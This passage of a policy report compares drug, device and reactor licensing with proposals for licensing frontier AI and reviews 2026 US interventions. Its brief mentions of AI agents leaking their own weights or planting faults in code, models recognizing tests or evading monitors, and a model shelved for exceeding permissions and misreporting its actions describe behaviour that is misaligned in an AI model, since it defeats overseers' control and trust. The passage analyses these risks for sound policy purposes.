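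A company that can make a safety change without waiting for approval may also be liable if it doesn't. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had sued Wyeth after losing part of her arm because a clinic injected its nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not have given a stronger warning without FDA approval. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the FDA's rules let companies strengthen a warning before the agency approved the change.

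The FDA treats most changes to a drug's formula as major, even if they affect only inactive ingredients. A European case supports this policy. In 1998, with regulators' approval, Johnson & Johnson replaced a human blood protein in its anemia drug Eprex with a synthetic stabilizer, partly to avoid any risk of infection. Over the next few years, more than 150 patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and they almost stopped making red blood cells. Researchers disagreed about the exact cause, but they suspected the new formula and its interaction with the syringes' rubber stoppers.

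The active ingredient had not changed, and the regulators who approved the new formula did not foresee the reaction. Like many side effects of new drugs, it was too rare to show up in a trial of ordinary size, so companies have to monitor for side effects after a major change as well as after the first approval.

A drug maker can ask the FDA to approve a protocol for a type of manufacturing change before making it. The protocol lists the tests the company will run and the results that will count as a pass. Once the FDA has approved it, the company may be able to report later changes of that type in a lower class. For example, a change that would otherwise have had to wait for approval might need only 30 days' notice if it passes the agreed tests.

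The rule also bars some companies from using a supplement to get a different drug approved. This limit applies to companies whose applications rely partly on studies they did not conduct. They need a new application to switch to a different active ingredient, turn a tablet into an injection, or change the inactive ingredients so much that the drug needs a new clinical study. They can still use a supplement for a different strength of the same drug.

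### Medical software with approved future changes

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if people use it to diagnose or treat disease. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which resembles drug approval. Most moderate-risk devices need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can go through De Novo classification.

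A device maker ordinarily must file a new submission with the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for machine-learning software, which makers often improve by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission.

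The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the FDA issued in August 2025 to replace a December 2024 version. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, it covers all three routes to market and describes when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a different approach that satisfies the law. A plan should have three parts:

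- A description of modifications lists each planned change, how it will affect the device and how often the maker expects to make such changes.
- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It gives the results that the new version must achieve.
- An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will limit the risks.

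The FDA recommended in 2024 that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. A promise to keep improving the model would not qualify. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The maker should say whether every copy will get the same update or hospitals will get different versions. Software that updates itself is also eligible, though the agency warned that it is more complex and suggested that makers limit what the automatic updates can do.

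The FDA must expressly authorize a maker's plan for a series of future changes to a device, whereas a company can start a drug trial if the agency simply doesn't respond. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales.

In one hypothetical case in the 2024 version, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained model that passes the agreed tests can go straight into use.

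In a variation, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict an emergency before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability, and since the plan contains no tests for it, the FDA expects a new submission. That is sensible, but it depends on the maker noticing the ability and wanting to advertise it. A model that acquired an ability nobody looked for might still pass every test in the plan.

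In another case, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a change that the plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol. The maker probably needs a new submission even if the new version is better, because the FDA approved the change only on the condition that it be tested as the protocol describes.

In February 2020, before the statute was enacted, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, which uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. In an action plan published the next January, the agency noted that the maker had used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. By the end of 2024, most of the submissions with such plans that the FDA had reviewed were for machine learning devices. The statute also allows plans for other devices, but the FDA's general device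 guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, was still a draft in May 2026.

Plans that a regulator approves in advance for updating a medical device resemble the agreed criteria in a reactor's combined license, except that the device maker checks its own results and releases the update without waiting for the regulator's finding.

### The attempt to approve developers

Before Congress allowed these plans, the FDA tried a more radical way to handle frequent updates. In 2017 it began its Software Precertification pilot to test whether it could examine each product less closely if the company had shown that it reliably built good software. The nine participants included Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Samsung.

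Under the proposed system, the FDA would first appraise a company on matters such as its leadership, testing, cybersecurity and handling of complaints. If the company did well, it would get a shorter review of each product, or no review for some low-risk ones. It would then send the agency data on how its products performed in use.

The FDA tested the idea in two ways, according to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). It re-examined applications it had already decided to see whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced some of the paperwork. It also planned to assemble mock applications using the new method and compare them with real ones going through ordinary review, which still determined whether the product could be sold.

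In the appraisals, the agency collected 250 measures that companies used to track their own software development. It sorted them into nine groups, such as defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. It found these measures more informative than written procedures alone, which had the same limitation at Zimmer, where the quality program had looked adequate on paper.

But the FDA had not set its criteria before the early appraisals, so the results were too vague to support a decision about a product. Short summaries also worked badly, because they raised more questions than they answered for reviewers who hadn't taken part in the appraisal. The agency concluded that reviewers needed either a full report or a simple statement that the company had passed.

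The legal problems were more immediate:

- A federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more parties, and the FDA kept the pilot to nine.
- The agency formally tried the method only on devices suited to De Novo classification, so it had few products to study.
- Any special conditions it set for one of those devices would also have covered equivalent devices from companies that had never been appraised.
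- It could not require participants to provide anything that existing law didn't already require.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It said the approach was impractical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quoted an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and who felt vindicated.

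New legislation would not remove every obstacle. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new or high-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers can still build a model that works poorly for patients unlike those in its training data. The report suggests using appraisals to shorten product reviews, so reviewers can focus on what the company's general practices don't show.

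### A fixed description to measure changes against

All of these rules depend on a record of what the regulator approved. For a reactor, this record is the final safety analysis report, which the utility must keep up to date. For a drug, it is the approved application, which describes the drug's ingredients, manufacturing process and specifications. For a device with a change control plan, it is the authorized version and its measured performance. Without such a record, a company can't tell whether a change is large or small. A system of change classes for frontier models would need an equivalent record, but it is less clear that one exists.

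An approval record is of little use once it no longer matches the product. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that its Millstone plant in Connecticut routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refueling, although the safety analysis had assumed that it would normally move about a third. The NRC later found many other differences between Millstone's reactors and their safety reports. All three reactors were shut by the spring of 1996, and one never restarted. That October the NRC asked every nuclear utility to explain how it knew that its plants matched their documents.

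The record used for comparison also has to stay fixed, or small changes can add up to a large one. Under section 50.59, engineers compare each change with the safety report as already updated for earlier changes. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC limits this accumulation. It generally treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if the increase is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit.

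Suppose the limit is 25 units and the original dose is 10, a gap of 15. The first change can add 1.5 units, a tenth of the gap, and the second can add 1.35, a tenth of what remains. After ten maximum-size changes, the gap is 15 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.2 units, and the dose has risen to 19.8. The dose never reaches the limit, but it has almost doubled without the NRC approving any of the changes.

In the FDA's example of the hospital alarm, the maker compares each update with the original device, which keeps small losses from adding up past the allowed limit. If the original detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points, every update must detect at least 88 percent. If the maker could compare each update with the previous version instead, five updates could each pass and together lower the detection rate to 80 percent.

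Section 515C contains a similar safeguard for devices that reach the market by being equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared or approved, without the changes made under the plan. The modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

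## Which AI decisions correspond to which licensing stage

Change control only works after a first approval, and proposals for licensing frontier AI disagree about when that approval should come. Approval just before general release would resemble the FDA's decision to let a drug go on sale, while approval before training would be closer to a reactor's construction permit. Between training and release, the developer makes several other decisions that a regulator or a safety committee could also control.

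### The main proposals

Most of the proposals date from 2023 and 2024. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) distinguished two licenses. A deployment license, which they compared to drug approval, would let a developer release a model widely after showing that it met safety standards. A development license would come earlier and cover training. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run.

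They wanted the earlier license partly because someone could steal a model before its release, and because developers already use unreleased models internally and show them to paid testers. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to create other products. Their precedents came from outside nuclear power and medicine. The United States requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, would require licenses only where there was evidence of large-scale risk and weaker rules seemed inadequate.

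*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one continuous process that starts before training:

1. A developer planning a very large training run applies for a Training Authorization. This document describes the model, the schedule and the expected growth in its abilities, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a Certification Basis, an itemized list of requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
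3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out how the developer may deploy the model and what it must keep doing to keep it safe.

The third step resembles the conformance check on a reactor with a combined license, except that the regulator writes the criteria during the work instead of before it. Writing them later gives reviewers more information, but the developer starts spending before it knows what it will have to prove.

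The report bases this design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types. It credits that process with an exceptional record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified that aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. As at San Onofre, the regulator had relied on the company's own account of a change to an older design.

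*Safe Before Sale*, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices. It proposes that developers prove safety to a regulator, which would examine evidence throughout a model's life and have to approve the model before it reaches the market. The AI Now Institute, in its 2024 report on lessons from the FDA, is more cautious about copying the agency. It values how approval forces companies to produce information, and it notes that the FDA also checks whether a product works.

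None of these proposals had become federal law by December 2026, but the idea still has supporters. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He had recently attended a closed briefing for U.S. senators where the idea came up, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). A week later, he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

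Hinton's proposal concerns release, but one of the dangers he described begins earlier. He warned that developers are already using AI to improve AI, which they can do with a model they never release. An approval requirement modeled only on the last stage of drug licensing would not stop them.

### Starting a large training run

The decision to start training most closely resembles a construction permit. The weights are random numbers at that point, so the model is as harmless as a reactor building with no fuel in it. The developer is about to commit a lot of money, and reviewers can judge only plans, using evidence such as the model's planned size and data, the security of the data center, the company's record and forecasts from smaller models. The developer can stop the run later and delete the weights, but it loses the money it has spent.

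A reviewer can still refuse approval on the basis of a developer's plans. An early check of management might have helped at Zimmer and Midland, and a reviewer can similarly check in advance whether an AI developer can protect its model weights from theft. Anderljung and colleagues' development license and the Training Authorization both include a review of security, and neither requires the reviewer to know how capable the finished model will be.

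Fuel loading is an obvious point for a reactor regulator to make a second decision, but AI training has no equivalent step because a model acquires its abilities gradually. Permission to train a model therefore also allows the developer to create the hazard, unless the regulator adds a stopping point partway through.

Refusal should cost an AI developer less than it cost the owners of Shoreham, because a data center has other uses. A company that is refused permission for a training run can still rent out the computers, serve existing customers or train a smaller model. But it may have already borrowed money in the expectation of a better model, so some pressure to approve the run would remain.

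### Computing power as the trigger

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it needs another way to decide which training runs require permission. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate for a typical language model is six times the number of weights it uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 1 trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just above the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. No model had reached that threshold when *Certified Safe* came out in 2024.

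A compute threshold is practical because the developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they run. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large runs. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as an initial filter, to be refined as regulators learned which models were dangerous.

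A fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but that would catch more small developers and more harmless models. *Certified Safe* lists a threshold's failure to screen out safe models among the main obstacles to its plan.

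The newer problem is that much of a model's ability now comes from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison in December 2026 that shows this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical scores at the end of pretraining, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5.

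A rule can count the operations in post-training too, but the total will barely rise if a modest amount of extra compute brings a large gain. A company could also start with another developer's published weights and pay only for the later training. The rule would have to include the original developer's compute, or a powerful model would be treated as a small project. Some models also perform better by working longer on each answer, which uses no training compute.

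These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to notify the regulator and pass a security check. If only models above the threshold go on to the later reviews, a dangerous model below it escapes all of them. A second trigger based on test results, regardless of compute, would catch some of these models.

### Continuing past a checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring tests on these copies, because dangerous abilities might appear before the run ends. *Certified Safe* proposes comparing the abilities at a checkpoint with the developer's earlier estimate. Reactor crews similarly raise power in steps and compare the plant's behavior with predictions.

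At this point, the model may be worth stealing, and further training may strengthen an unwanted ability. The developer can undo this step more easily than any later one, because it can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only time and computing costs.

Tests of a partly trained model give less certain evidence. The model may do badly because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, even though it has most of the knowledge it needs, so a useful test involves giving a copy of the model some post-training first. Scoring can also mislead, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

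Operators of the Fermi 1 reactor measured unexpectedly hot coolant months before two fuel assemblies began to melt, but they kept running the reactor without finding the cause. A rule that only required measurements would have made no difference. The rules for a checkpoint review should therefore set in advance how large a gap between forecast and result will stop the run until someone explains it.

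Stopping partway is commercially possible. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders said in November 2026 that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." OpenAI chose to pause, so the case is little evidence of how it would respond to an outside order.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment most closely resembles a drug's first human trial. In both, the product moves from controlled tests to real conditions, but only among a limited group. The reviewer has laboratory results and a monitoring plan, and can set conditions on how fast exposure grows. After the TGN1412 trial, experts advised researchers to dose one volunteer and wait before dosing the next. A developer can similarly give a model to one team, with few permissions, before letting thousands of copies work across the company.

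Volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk mainly to themselves, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's systems could leak its own weights, plant faults in software that outsiders rely on, or speed up the development of a more capable successor. The developer can cut off the agent's access within minutes, but removing its work could take much longer. If the agent has written part of the code for training its successor, for example, somebody has to find and recheck that code.

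Outsiders have started to collect evidence at this stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI does on its own, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers.

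METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reviewer with a veto would have to decide despite the same uncertainty. An outside reader can't judge whether the reviewer decided well if the company can remove the main evidence from the public version.

Internal deployment is probably the largest gap that a release license leaves. It could become a loophole like the research exemption that let Merrell hand out thalidomide in the United States. If only release needs approval, a developer might use a model that was denied release for most of its own work, or to produce software and research for sale. *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, as the first challenge its plan would face.

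### Limited release

Giving selected customers access to a model resembles the second and third phases of drug testing, when more people use the product and the company learns how it performs outside the laboratory. At this stage, outsiders can misuse the model or find ways around its safeguards. The developer can withdraw access, but customers keep the answers they already have.

Those answers can help someone build another model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training a version of Meta's LLaMA on responses from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues cite the project as an example of how fast abilities can spread, but note that later research found the copy fell short of the original.

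Limited release can produce data much faster than a drug trial. If a model fails dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a million conversations should contain about ten such failures. A drug trial with 3,000 patients would have little chance of catching a side effect that rare. But patients don't try to trigger side effects, while some users of an AI model search hard for its weaknesses, and selected customers are less likely to do this than the general public. The FDA has refused drugs because the patients in the trials were unlike those who would take them, and a reviewer of an AI release should check for the same mismatch between early customers and later users.

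Before a trial, drug sponsors write down what they will measure and what would count as failure. A test release without such a plan may still reveal bugs, but it gives the reviewer a weak basis for refusing the next step.

### General release as an online service

General release clearly corresponds to marketing approval, and most of the proposals treat it as the central decision. Misuse can happen on a very large scale at this stage. The reviewer has the full set of tests and experience from internal use and limited release. A developer that keeps the weights can restrict or shut down the service, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug, but it can't reverse harm that users have already caused.

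Approval need not be a simple yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, even after foreseeable improvements to the model, the developer can release it with no extra restrictions under the frontier AI rules.
- If tests find no severe risk but leave serious doubt, the developer monitors the model closely and limits who can receive the weights. After a period such as 12 months, the regulator could lift these restrictions.
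- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer checks customers' identities, blocks certain uses and proves that the safeguards work.
- If it can't control a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

The deployment card in *Certified Safe* serves a similar purpose. Both resemble a drug label, which states who should take the drug and with what precautions, though a general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses.

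Companies already block their own releases. IT之家 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its newest model because tests raised concerns about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at sustained difficult work but still fell short in handling permissions and reporting its own actions. A test of abilities alone would have shown the improvement and missed these shortcomings.

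### Publishing the weights

Neither reactor nor drug licensing has a stage that closely matches the decision to publish a model's weights. Marketing approval for drugs is the nearest, but the FDA can take a drug off the market, while published weights can be copied without limit and can't be recalled. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards and train the model further.

Restricting who receives a model's weights may not keep them private. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to Anderljung and colleagues. A reviewer should therefore treat sharing weights with a large group as publication.

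The tests must also be harsher than those for an online service. Reviewers need to know what the model can do after a determined user has trained away its refusals, since safeguards that depend on the developer's servers no longer help. They also need to leave a safety margin for improvements that other people will discover later. The 12-month monitoring period suggests that the developer could offer the model online first and publish the weights only if no severe risk emerges. That would delay researchers and companies that depend on open models, but it would give the developer a chance to withdraw the model before its release becomes irreversible.

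### Updating a released model

The closest match is between updating a released model and the change control that applies to reactors and drugs after approval. An update can give the model a new ability, weaken a safeguard or connect the model to a tool that the original tests did not cover. The reviewer can run the same tests on the old and new versions, and the developer can usually restore the old one.

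Anderljung and colleagues say that outside reviewers should be able to assess proposed changes quickly, before a developer puts them into use. They also recommend repeating the risk assessment if important new information about a model's abilities emerges after release, even if the developer has changed nothing. Similarly, a drug can get a new safety warning even though its formula has stayed the same.

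A change rule should classify an update by what the new version can do and what it can reach, compared with a fixed earlier version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining score, but *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. A rule that called an update minor because the pretrained model was about as good as before would have missed most of that difference.

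### Approval by capability level

All the decisions so far are steps in the life of one model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a veto that would instead depend on how capable models had become. The company's position has changed since 2023, when its leaders compared superintelligence to nuclear power but opposed requiring licenses or audits for less capable systems, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

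OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but passing each one would "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the proposal asks several companies to agree because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

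OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity. Its chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that progress in AI comes mostly from training models to predict text better, so developers should track how well models do this. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

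*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, which uses internal code kept out of training. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

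*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage describing a proposal for staged limits. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested.

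Loss has advantages as a trigger. It falls gradually and predictably during pretraining, so developers can stop before reaching a limit. It also reflects efficiency improvements that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who makes this point and calls perplexity a much better guide than compute alone.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

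Loss can even rank models in the wrong order of capability. In oaoage's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 versus 149). A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, especially if a cap gave companies a strong reason to put all their effort into post-training.

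Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Each company tests its models on its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared test passage that none of them had used in training.

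Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research. A combination would be harder to game but also harder to run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If reviews are slow, reviewers might therefore still be judging the safeguards for one limit when developers reach the next.

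OpenAI's plan resembles raising a reactor's power in steps, because the operator has to show that things are under control before going higher. However, a reactor crew can lower the power within minutes, whereas a developer that crosses a capability limit has a more capable model until it deletes every copy. No design document gives a maximum capability for a model, as one does for a reactor's power. AI companies also don't yet have a common scale for capability like the units every nuclear plant uses to measure power.

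The NRC decides whether a plant may go above its low-power limit. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer, though Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators placed inside the companies. As proposed in November, the limits are promises between competitors, and they would become veto points only if the agreement gave a named reviewer the power to refuse.

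The table rates how closely each AI decision fits the older stage.

| AI decision | Nearest stage | Closeness of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Construction permit | Good for security and management; poor for the model's abilities, which emerge without a step like fuel loading |
| Continue past a checkpoint | Raising reactor power in steps | Good, if an unexplained result stops the run |
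| Deploy internally | First human trial | Fair; exposure can grow slowly, but the risk extends beyond the people taking part |
| Release to selected users | Phase 2 and 3 trials | Fair; data arrive quickly, but selected users may be unlike the public |
| Release as an online service | Marketing approval | Good for the form of the decision; weaker for a product with no fixed uses |
| Publish the weights | Marketing approval | Poor, because the developer can't withdraw them |
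| Update a released model | Change control after approval | Good for the procedure; uncertain for deciding which changes are small |
| Cross an agreed capability limit | Raising reactor power in steps | Fair; the steps are similar, but there is no common scale, known maximum or outside reviewer |

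## Who can stop an AI model today

In December 2026, no American law required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, but the federal government had forced two models off the market that June and limited the first release of a third. The European Union can demand that a developer withdraw a model already on sale. Developers still control nearly every earlier decision, including whether to start a training run and when to let their own staff use the model.

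### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

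The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

Officials may test a model, but the order gives them no power to refuse its release. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that disputes a designation cannot appeal under the order.

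The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

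The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before a public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree never to release it more widely.

A company that files an IND knows when its 30-day review begins and what happens when it ends. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that AI developers know neither about their own review period. She wants officials to let a model go ahead at the deadline unless they invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons, which would make the arrangement a default-permit review.

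### Two interventions in June

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1. The company had already been cautious with Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported in early June that it was available only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, though Anthropic had just added 150 organizations.

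Export controls restrict what companies send abroad and what they share with foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that can't reliably identify its foreign users may have to shut off a service for everyone to comply. The order's effect resembled that of a clinical hold on a trial already under way. Unlike the first order at Midland, it worked immediately. Anthropic's customers learned without warning that the government could shut off a supplier's service.

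The government delayed the broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a formal order. OpenAI announced the model on June 26 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

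OpenAI may have been free to refuse the request, but it had good reason to agree because officials were keeping a competitor's best models off the market around the same time.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these actions amount to de facto licensing, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it first and when the public can have it. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president acted without a clear law, published standards or court review, and that their absence would also make favoritism hard to detect.

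The administration denies that it is licensing AI. Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan argued that progress would slow if an agency made developers hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model.

Krishnan is right that nothing like the FDA exists for AI. No agency has reviewers who must examine every frontier model and explain a refusal. The think tank is also right that the government had an effective veto in June, since one company withdrew its models and another held back a launch. But approval regulation also requires decisions based on test results. Outsiders can't tell whether test results decided either case, so the June events don't show that the government had a regular system for deciding when to stop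 a release.

### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found on September 10 that the framework was still secret. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release it.

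Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the framework would leave out some models whose weights developers publish. If so, officials would not vet some of the releases that are hardest to undo. The exemption makes practical sense if the cheaper models are well behind the frontier, but officials would have to notice when those models catch up.

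The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read the framework, while most developers of open models had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

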